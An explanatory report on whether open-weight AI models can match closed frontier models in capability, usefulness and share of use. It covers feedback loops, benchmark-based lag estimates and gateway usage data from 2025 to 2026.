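# Can open-weight AI models match closed frontier labs? Feedback, integration and distribution

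## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or commands for other software in answer to a request. What it can do depends mostly on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training has set. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without asking permission. On 3 December 2026 the leader among models with published weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood at a score that a Claude model from the American company Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier, by the count that the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) gives in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

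A common reason for doubting that this gap can close is that open-weight developers learn less from their users. A company that serves its own model sees what people ask of it, which answers they accept and where they give up, and it can train the next version on that data. A company that gives its weights away gets no such data from many of the people who run them. This argument contains several claims, and a person could accept some and reject others.

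### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A *closed model* is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's products or paid interface (API). One example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Raschka ranks first among closed models. People use it through Anthropic's apps or send requests to the API from their own software, but they never get a copy of the weights.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights others can download and run, whether or not the developer publishes its data and training code. The current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which put the weights on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, in early November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at any one time. Even at half a byte per weight, the file would take up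 1.4 terabytes, so nearly all its users will run the model on a company's servers.

An *open-source model* comes with more than its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Version 1.0 of that definition requires a developer to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer need not release all the data, but must describe even the data it cannot share. In the FAQ for *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the organisation says the aim is to let people "meaningfully fork" a system, that is, take it in a new direction with the same means as its first developers had.

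The American research institute Ai2 works this way. In November 2025 it released its Olmo 3 models with what *Olmo 3* calls the entire model flow, so that outsiders can trace the result back to the training data. On 30 November 2026 it added Olmicro, five small models with code, logs and copies of the weights saved throughout training. Ai2 made them because researchers often get only the final weights, which are not enough to work out how a model developed. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

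Near the frontier, no models are open-source in this strict sense. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. The models competing with the closed labs are therefore open-weight, though much of the writing about them calls them open-source. For example, Manchanda, Boettcher and colleagues count Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral as open-source in *The Open-Source Advantage in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), although neither company published its training data.

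The difference affects what outsiders can contribute. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, compares the full recipe to an open-source operating system such as Linux, and published weights to one installed version of a program. In the best cases, people can improve a recipe's data or code and see their improvement in the next model, which they can't do with weights alone.

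### How a model is made, and where feedback can enter

*Feedback* here means information from real use that can improve a model, such as a rating, a correction, or an edit that the user keeps or undoes. It enters a model differently at each stage of the lifecycle.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens, units of roughly a short word, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. The developer can include user conversations in the text, but a question and the model's answer are, on their own, poor evidence of whether the answer was good.

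Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks with tools. Typically the developer first trains the model on examples of good answers, then has people or another model compare pairs of answers and trains it towards the preferred ones. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a person, a program or another model scores the result. Training then shifts the weights towards whatever earned high scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains over its predecessor came from post-training. Moonshot describes it on its Kimi blog as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. The score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

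This is also where feedback is easiest to use. A correction can serve as a worked example, and a choice between two answers is a comparison. An edit that the user keeps can count as a high score, and one that the user undoes as a low one. Even a record of where people gave up can help the developer choose which tasks to train on next. But much reinforcement learning depends on *on-policy data*, meaning data produced by the version of the model being trained, because scoring an answer that this version would never give does little to help adjust it. A lab that serves the version it is training can collect such data directly from its users, but logs from last year's model are not on-policy.

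Lambert thinks the names of the stages may change. Post-training used to mean everything a developer did to a base model. The part that produces a general reasoning agent is becoming as opaque to outsiders as large-scale pretraining, and may come to count as a separate stage. Fewer developers now release their base models, so outsiders who want to adapt a model increasingly start from a finished agent.

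In deployment, the last stage, the developer or another host runs the model on servers to answer requests. Nothing a user types changes the weights, so a model improves from use only if somebody records that use and includes it in a later round of training. In the meantime, feedback can improve the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and shows its output to the user. For example, a team can fix a badly worded instruction on the day they notice it.

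Economists use the term *data-enabled learning* for improvement from customers' data, and they distinguish two forms. Learning across users pools the data, so one person's correction helps everybody. Learning specific to one user helps only that user, as when an assistant remembers a firm's house style.

### One trainer, many hosts and users

The leading open-weight models are Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek's V4 models, Z.ai's GLM models, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Muse Spark Open, Amazon's Ergo and Nvidia's Nemotron. Each company trains its models about as centrally as Anthropic does. Many other people take part afterwards, by hosting, using and adapting the models.

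The simplest case is hosting, in which other companies can serve the published weights and sell access. Huawei, for example, announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own AI chips, as TechNode reported. Adaptation usually means fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on data for one job. A popular method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning cheap by training far fewer numbers. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a much larger weight matrix. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has nearly 17 million numbers. A 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix together have 131,072, less than one per cent as many.

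The result is many variants, including more than 170,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen among the over three million public models on Hugging Face, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Counting variants overstates how widely the work is spread, though. The financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reported from an earlier Hugging Face survey that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Large companies also adapt existing models. Most of the American open releases above 100 billion weights in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models.

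Whoever runs an open-weight model can see how people use it. If somebody uses Kimi K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's own app, Moonshot sees the request, just as Anthropic sees people using Claude. If the request goes to another host, that host sees it. If a bank runs the weights in its own building, nobody outside the bank sees anything.

Moonshot can itself observe a fair amount of how people use the model. It sold the model through its apps and API from 23 October and published the weights only on 4 November, so for twelve days every user was a Moonshot user. With earlier models, some users stayed with Moonshot even after it published the weights. Lambert observes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that demand for Moonshot's and Z.ai's own coding subscriptions is very high even though the models are open, since most people would rather pay for a cheap ready-made interface than work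 out how to run a model themselves. But only Moonshot trains Kimi, so whatever the other hosts and the bank learn would improve the next version only if it reached Moonshot.

### Three things "match" can mean

Two models have *equal capability* if they get the same scores on the same tests under the same conditions. Whether they do depends on whose tests are used. When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo, it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on a public coding test but far lower on Amazon's private coding tasks.

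*Equal usefulness as a product* concerns what a person can get done with the whole package: weights, harness, tools, speed, price and support. Two models with identical scores may differ a good deal in usefulness. Mozilla found in a survey of developers that open models reach production less often than closed ones, which it attributes to the tooling rather than the models' capability. But a closed model with a better score can be useless to a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records off-site.

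*Equal share of use* concerns how much of the world's AI work runs on each kind of model, and the result depends on the unit used to measure that work. Suppose one model sorts a billion emails at a very low price and another answers a million hard legal questions at a high price. The first may have the larger share of requests and the second the larger share of revenue.

A model can succeed in one sense without succeeding in another. A cheap model that is less capable than the best can still take a large share of use, and a model that equals the best can go unused because people already have something else on their computers.

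### The case against the open side

The argument from users has five premises:

1. Use of a model yields information that improves the model.
2. More of this information in one place keeps helping.
3. Open-weight use scatters the information over many hosts, products and private machines.
4. No substitute makes up for the loss.
5. Integration and distribution bring closed providers more users, and this feeds the loop.

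If the first four are true, closed labs have a lasting advantage in capability, provided both sides have equal chips, money and staff. If the fifth is also true, the advantage grows, because more users provide more feedback, which improves the model and so attracts more users.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave the best-known recent version of the first premise. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, and has no reason to pay for it afterwards. Nadella (2026), in *Reverse Information Paradox*, argues that with AI the buyer is the one who gives knowledge away. A company has to reveal its own know-how to get good work out of the model, so the seller learns more about the company with every use. Nadella is not a neutral source, because Microsoft helped to build what he warns against, as The Next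 Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* pointed out. His essay is about what a provider is in a position to learn. Whether the provider may train on a customer's data, and whether doing so improves the model, are separate questions.

The argument depends on the second premise more than it seems to, and the premise has to hold at the scale where the two sides differ. If the first million corrections fixed nearly everything that corrections can fix, a closed lab with a hundred million would have little advantage over an open-weight developer with a million from its own app, and it would hardly matter to that developer that the rest are scattered.

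As Moonshot's case shows, the third premise is a matter of degree. The fourth is the broadest because it rules out every alternative source of improvement, so a single good enough substitute would refute it. The alternatives include automatic tests that score a program without any user, paid experts, schemes for pooling feedback among hosts, and *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

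The fifth premise could be true even if all the others were false. Closed providers might keep their share of use through users' habits, or through the software their assistants come with, even if they learned nothing from those users.

### The case for the open side

People on the other side point to how many people can work with a model once its weights are public. They expect thousands of firms, researchers and hobbyists to try things that no single lab would think of or bother with. Manchanda and colleagues see this as distributed innovation, in which people make progress by building on each other's contributions. Lambert focuses on the small tasks that an agent repeats tens or hundreds of times. He estimates that a small open model with a few LoRA adapters could do these at ten times the speed and a hundredth of the cost. He thinks few people have seriously tried this, so it is more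 an opportunity than a demonstrated result.

When adaptation is cheap, a firm can train its own copy of a model on feedback that never reaches the original developer, so scattered feedback is not necessarily lost. Amazon says its customers want open weights so they can run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Some of that data would never have gone to a closed lab. *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (Battelle, 2026) describes a similar proposal from Nadella, that companies build their own learning loops, independent of any one AI platform. Battelle adds that the plan would conveniently have them rely on companies like Microsoft, which had announced its own business models the week before.

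Open weights also affect price. Any number of hosts can sell access to the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run, while the owner of a closed model has no rival selling the same thing. Moonshot itself launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Buyers have begun to care about price, and in June 2026 analysts at the bank UBS found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, as the journalist 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Companies commonly do this by sending only the hardest tasks to the most expensive models, which leaves much of the ordinary work for cheaper ones.

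If all this is right, open-weight models could together match closed ones in usefulness and share of use across much of the economy, even if no single open-weight model ever equals the best closed one. Advocates of open models disagree about whether they could also catch up in capability. Manchanda and colleagues think open models could match or even surpass closed ones in performance, given money, good data and better methods. Lambert expects the capability gap to grow, and would rather see open developers work on problems that the closed labs neglect. The obvious objection to both views is that when a bank fine-tunes a model, it improves only its own copy, while the next base model still has to come from a company that can pay for it and may never learn what the bank found out.

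Much of the answer depends on what there is to learn from users. Some lessons are general, such as when an agent should stop and ask instead of continuing, and a lab that pools them can improve its model for everyone. Other lessons are local, such as the layout of one insurer's claim forms, and a firm with its own copy of the weights loses little by keeping those lessons to itself.

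## How far open-weight models trail in capability

If closed labs gain much from what they learn from users, some of that gain should already show in their models' capabilities. The most direct evidence is the *capability lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Even an exact figure could not isolate the part that comes from users, because the lag reflects every advantage a closed lab has, including chips, money and staff.

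### How to measure the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take the best score that any open-weight model has reached by day *t* and find the first day, *s*, on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The lag is *t* − *s*.

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Raschka put the lag at 93 days because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until such a model appears, so it is always smallest at a model's release. The initial lag would be only 52 days if measured on the day Moonshot began selling access to the model, twelve days before it published the weights.

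Amazon's Ergo came out on 1 December but did not shorten the lag, because it scored lower than Kimi. Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, which put it 175 days behind at release. The earlier launches in Raschka's count show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in summer 2026.

Raschka's scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On its Progress Index, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to work out each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The method can compare models from different years even though the tests have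 changed.

Past lags cannot show how long open-weight models will need to reach 368. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* measured past lags in the same way and made the forecast in its title. On that day, Raschka counted 93 days.

### Averages over many tests

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it used the index to measure how long open-weight models took to match the best closed models. Since January 2023 they had needed an average of 3.5 months, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3. The gap in score at any one time averaged 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

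In May 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months under this lenient rule, and six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher. The difference in score averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

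The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the newer figure lies well inside the earlier interval and the two analyses cover periods of very different lengths.

Lags on specialised tests have been longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the lag was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

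The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range with its own tests. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model must break into without help. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

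AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. If it lost track of the plan, the same problem would affect long tasks in other fields. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested the stronger Kimi K3 but had results from only one cyber benchmark, with 41 tasks. The Decoder judged that the outcome fitted AISI's range.

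### Where the gap is small and where it is large

Open-weight models do best in some kinds of programming. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison of Kimi K3 with the closed models of the time, K3 entered one ranking of website and interface code in first place. In that ranking, developers vote between two results without knowing which model produced them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent works by typing commands, K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol scored 88.8. K3 also won tests of writing whole programs, editing spreadsheets and researching on the web. On FrontierSWE, which uses real software-engineering requests, K3 scored 81.2 and lost to Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.6.

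The gap is wider in professional knowledge work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, the largest Elo difference among the tests both models took. In the current version of GDPval-AA, models produce finished files for 220 tasks, and a panel of judges compares the files in pairs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On the usual scale for Elo, a rating system from chess, a 92-point lead means judges would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63 of 100 comparisons and K3's in about 37.

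The gap was widest on very long documents. In a test where the model must find several facts hidden in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. This probably overstates the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, because by September DeepSeek V4 Pro was no longer the best open-weight model. Mozilla also notes that the companies selling the models ran most of the tests in its comparison. That matters more for a half-point difference on terminal tasks than for the blind votes on interface code.

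### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own set of tests, fixed before it saw any results, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

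The two sets of results differ mainly on material that developers could not have seen. On three mathematics competitions with public questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97%, at most three percentage points behind GPT-5.5. DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote but has not published. It requires rewriting a command-line program in another programming language. On a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders have seen, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

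CAISI combines such results with the simplest form of item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

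GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months later. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on two of three mathematics tests and came close on the third, but on PortBench it scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI judged its overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards for these comparisons, so those models may perform less well for customers.

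A broader sample of 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons also shows a larger lag on private tests. In spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Developers reported some of the older scores themselves, and outsiders have seen parts of some of the private tests.

The estimates for a single pair of models can differ by a factor of three or more. The lowest come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies the backward-looking method to the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis product.

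| Source and type of test | DeepSeek V4 Pro, lag at release | GLM-5.2, lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | over 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all fields together | about 8 months | about 6 months |

*Training towards benchmarks* probably explains part of the spread. Without copying a public test's questions, a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble them and run reinforcement learning on those tasks, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. All developers have some reason to do this, but Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the Chinese open-weight labs do it slightly more because they need to be seen close behind the leaders. He adds that American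 labs pay very large sums for new training tasks, which the labs following them can buy later at a steep discount. Access to these discounted tasks, together with distillation, helps keep the lag on familiar tests short. He also considers these labs' models strong and thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to test preparation alone.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark belongs to an era. Its designers build it to separate the models of the day, developers train towards it until nearly all models score well, and then people lose interest. A single trend line through several years of scores would therefore mix tests that were hard at different times. The researchers divide the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning models and agents, with separate tests for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to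 match each era's first leading closed model. They find that this time has halved with each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview in the reasoning era and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent era.

Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and measuring against the closed model that began each era favours the open side. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.7. The result also depends on which tests represent each era. According to Cloutier and colleagues, DeepSeek closed the gap to o1-preview in May 2025 with an updated R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, from about August 2025, compared the same models on WeirdML, a set of 19 deliberately unusual machine-learning tasks. The updated R1 still fell short on those tasks, and no open-weight model had caught up with o1-preview eleven months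 after its release.

Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index, which was current on 1 September 2026. By November, version 5.0.1 had dropped five of them, including the knowledge-work test on which Fable 5 had its large lead, and replaced the other four with newer versions. Updating the tests is a sensible way to keep the index difficult, but it makes a lag on one version hard to compare with a lag on the next.

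Most estimates also leave out models that closed labs have not released. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who estimate a delay of about 114 days for Fable 5. Open-weight developers also test their models before release, so adding the whole delay would overstate the lag. But if closed labs wait longer, for safety or commercial reasons, the gap between the two sides' in-house models is larger than in published estimates.

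Scores can also miss *robustness*, which is how reliably a model handles requests its developers did not foresee. Lambert finds that he has to clear an agent's working memory and start again more often with open-weight models than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Cloutier and colleagues also prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their own combined score, partly because Anthropic has built better products around Fable. These are the impressions of a few heavy users, though they agree with the results on unpublished tests.

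Some testing errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. A host with a faulty set-up can lower a model's scores without anybody noticing. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and first reproducing some of the developer's published results. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its set-up to them. Such errors might explain a few points on a test, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between 44% and 78% on PortBench, where CAISI had made those checks.

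### Whether the gap will widen

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (February 2026) estimated that open-weight models were about six months behind closed ones and thought the future lag would most likely be six to nine months. By the middle of the year, he expected the American closed labs to pull clearly ahead.

One of his reasons is that the industry shifts its focus to new kinds of task every 12 to 18 months, and it is now moving from code towards law, accounting and healthcare. Developers can find vast amounts of code on public sites and check automatically whether a program runs, but examples of good legal or medical work are mostly private, and grading such work takes an expert.

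Another reason is feedback from real use. In Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that reinforcement learning has made this feedback more valuable, since people now use agents such as Claude Code in their jobs. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed labs could dominate, perhaps by training directly on users' reactions. He also expects Chinese open-weight labs to have funding trouble, possibly before the end of 2026, and the effect to show in their models three to nine months later. That prediction is too recent to check.

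Lambert himself points out the main difficulty for his view, saying he is surprised that closed labs' lead has not grown even though they have had far more computing power for some time. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, but the two models scored 150.0 and 148.2 on the ECI. The computation estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot had almost six more months to learn from other labs' methods. Lambert suggests that diminishing returns may partly explain why the lead has not grown, since each further step in performance seems to require several times as much computation as the one before.

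Several measures show the gap narrowing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026. AISI's cyber estimate also fell. On Epoch's index, the gap averaged 8 points earlier in the year and was 5 points on 1 September, by Mozilla's reading. These results are strong evidence against the idea that closed labs are already pulling away in coding and other well-tested skills, but weaker evidence against Lambert's forecast, which is mainly about work that few tests cover yet. He admits that evidence on such work is very limited. Fable 5's lead on GDPval-AA supports his forecast, but it is one result, from a test that Artificial Analysis has since removed from its main index.

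### When a constant lag means a growing gap

Even if the lag in months stays the same, the difference in ability can grow. METR, which tests AI models, measures ability by a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half its attempts. If the best closed model's horizon doubles every *T* months and open-weight models follow *L* months behind, the closed model's horizon is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long as theirs.

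Mozilla fitted METR's data and found that open-weight models trail closed models by 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model can. When the closed model can handle a 12-hour task, as Claude Opus 4.6 roughly could, the open-weight model can handle one of about 7 hours. If the doubling time halved to 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 2^1.6, or about 3, and the open-weight model would handle only about 4 hours when the closed model reached 12. To keep the old ratio, open-weight developers would have to cut their lag to 2.2 months.

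Closed labs have been releasing models faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that leading closed releases were an average of 213 days apart in the era of early scaling and 51 days apart in the era of agents. A lag of 93 days is less than half the first interval but almost twice the second. In Mozilla's fit, however, the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up. Mozilla calls the calculation simplified, and a small change in either rate could reverse the result.

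How much the ratio matters to a user depends on the length of the task. According to Mozilla, the choice of model made a difference for tasks of 8 to 12 hours, while either model was good enough for shorter tasks and neither was for longer ones. Those limits are too sharp, because a model still fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, and an open-weight model with a 7-hour horizon would also fail at many shorter tasks. But for a task that takes a person twenty minutes, both models are well within their limits, and a buyer has more reason to compare their prices.

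## How much open-weight models are used, and for what

Many buyers compared prices in 2026. Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs a *gateway*, a service that lets a customer's software send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. Open-weight models handled 7% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). But they accounted for only 14% of customers' spending on the gateway that August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

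### Four measures of use

*Tokens* measure how much text models read and write. Hosts bill by the token, so they have exact counts, but these are a poor guide to how much work people got done because agents reread long files and records of their own earlier steps. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model built for long agent tasks, takes about twelve times as many tokens per request as the older Kimi K2.5.

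A *request* is one call by software to a model, whether the output is a one-word label or a whole program. According to Mozilla's figures, Google had the most requests on OpenRouter, another large gateway, for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026.

*Spending* better reflects what the work is worth to the buyer, and closed models clearly lead on this measure. Anthropic alone received 64% of the spending on Vercel's gateway in August. However, a price cut looks like a drop in use when use is measured by spending.

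The fourth measure is the number of *people*, or companies, using the models. Open models lead narrowly among developers, with 79% using them and 71% using closed ones in Mozilla's survey. Token totals can hide a change in who uses a model. For example, Claude Fable 5 returned to Vercel's gateway on 1 July after US export controls had kept it off for three weeks. Its daily tokens returned almost exactly to their old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before.

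The argument from users depends more on how many people use a model than on how many tokens it processes. A program that sorts a million emails overnight uses many tokens without anyone reacting to the answers, while a programmer who rejects ten edits in an afternoon gives ten pieces of feedback.

### Closed models' lead in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, made one of the first large comparisons of model use and price. They collected daily token counts and prices for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, and estimated each model's revenue by multiplying its tokens by the lowest price any host charged. They also added test scores from Artificial Analysis and from LM Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers.

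Closed models took about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models. But on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, the open-weight models that people used averaged 89.6% of the closed models' score. Open-weight models took 27 weeks to match a new best closed score on GPQA in the first half of 2024, but only 13 weeks a year later.

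To find out whether price and scores could explain the closed lead, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to the models' use in July 2025:

log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ (benchmark scores) + β₃ (open) + error

The coefficient β₃ measures how much less people used an open-weight model than a closed one with the same price and test scores. Nagle and Yue estimated it at between −1.0 and −2.1, depending on which scores they included. Since e^−1.0 is about 0.37 and e^−2.1 about 0.12, people used 63% to 88% fewer tokens with an open-weight model than with its closed equivalent. The result was no longer statistically significant when they let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models. They also call the equation descriptive, because it leaves out reputation, reliability and everything else that might make people prefer a closed model.

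Some choices of model looked wasteful. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA and on a programming test, and it cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue simulated moving traffic to an open-weight model wherever one was both cheaper and higher-scoring, and found that OpenRouter's customers would have spent about 70% less. Extended to the whole market, the estimated saving is $24.8 billion for 2025.

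The $24.8 billion is a rough guess that scales up the results from one website by a factor of about 190 and leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle admits in an interview with Eastwood (*AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*) that this cost can be high, because companies build other software around a closed model and keep refining it. A model with 90% of the score may also be worth much less than 90% as much to a buyer. If the closed model gets 80 questions in 100 right and the open-weight one gets 72, the buyer has 28 mistakes to find instead of 20, which is 40% more.

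Nagle and Yue also simulated a market without open-weight models. If users of those models had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5%. The increase was small because few people used open-weight models at the time, and those who did could have switched to cheap closed ones, such as the smallest versions of Google's Gemini.

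### The change in 2026

Within a year, open-weight models had overtaken closed models in token use. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter by August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them from Chinese companies. In a snapshot of OpenRouter's traffic, the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models received 69.1% of the tokens that went to named models. On Vercel's gateway the change took only a few months, and the open-weight share first exceeded 70% in October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

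| Gateway and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

Closed models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from over 96% in the spring to about 91% in July and 86% in August, the latest month with a spending figure. These figures slightly understate the open-weight share, because Vercel counts only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and leaves out models such as Alibaba's Qwen. Vercel also values all traffic at list prices, so a price rise can look like growth. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output-token prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla, which probably accounts for some of that month's rise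 in the open-weight share.

Use of closed models grew even as their share fell. Total tokens on the gateway rose by 59% in July. If open-weight models went from 29% to 36% of that growing total, their tokens almost doubled, while tokens for all other models rose by about 43%. Much of the new open-weight traffic seems to have been work that nobody had given to a model before. Vercel says this of Kimi K3, which hardly reduced the use of Moonshot's older models when it arrived.

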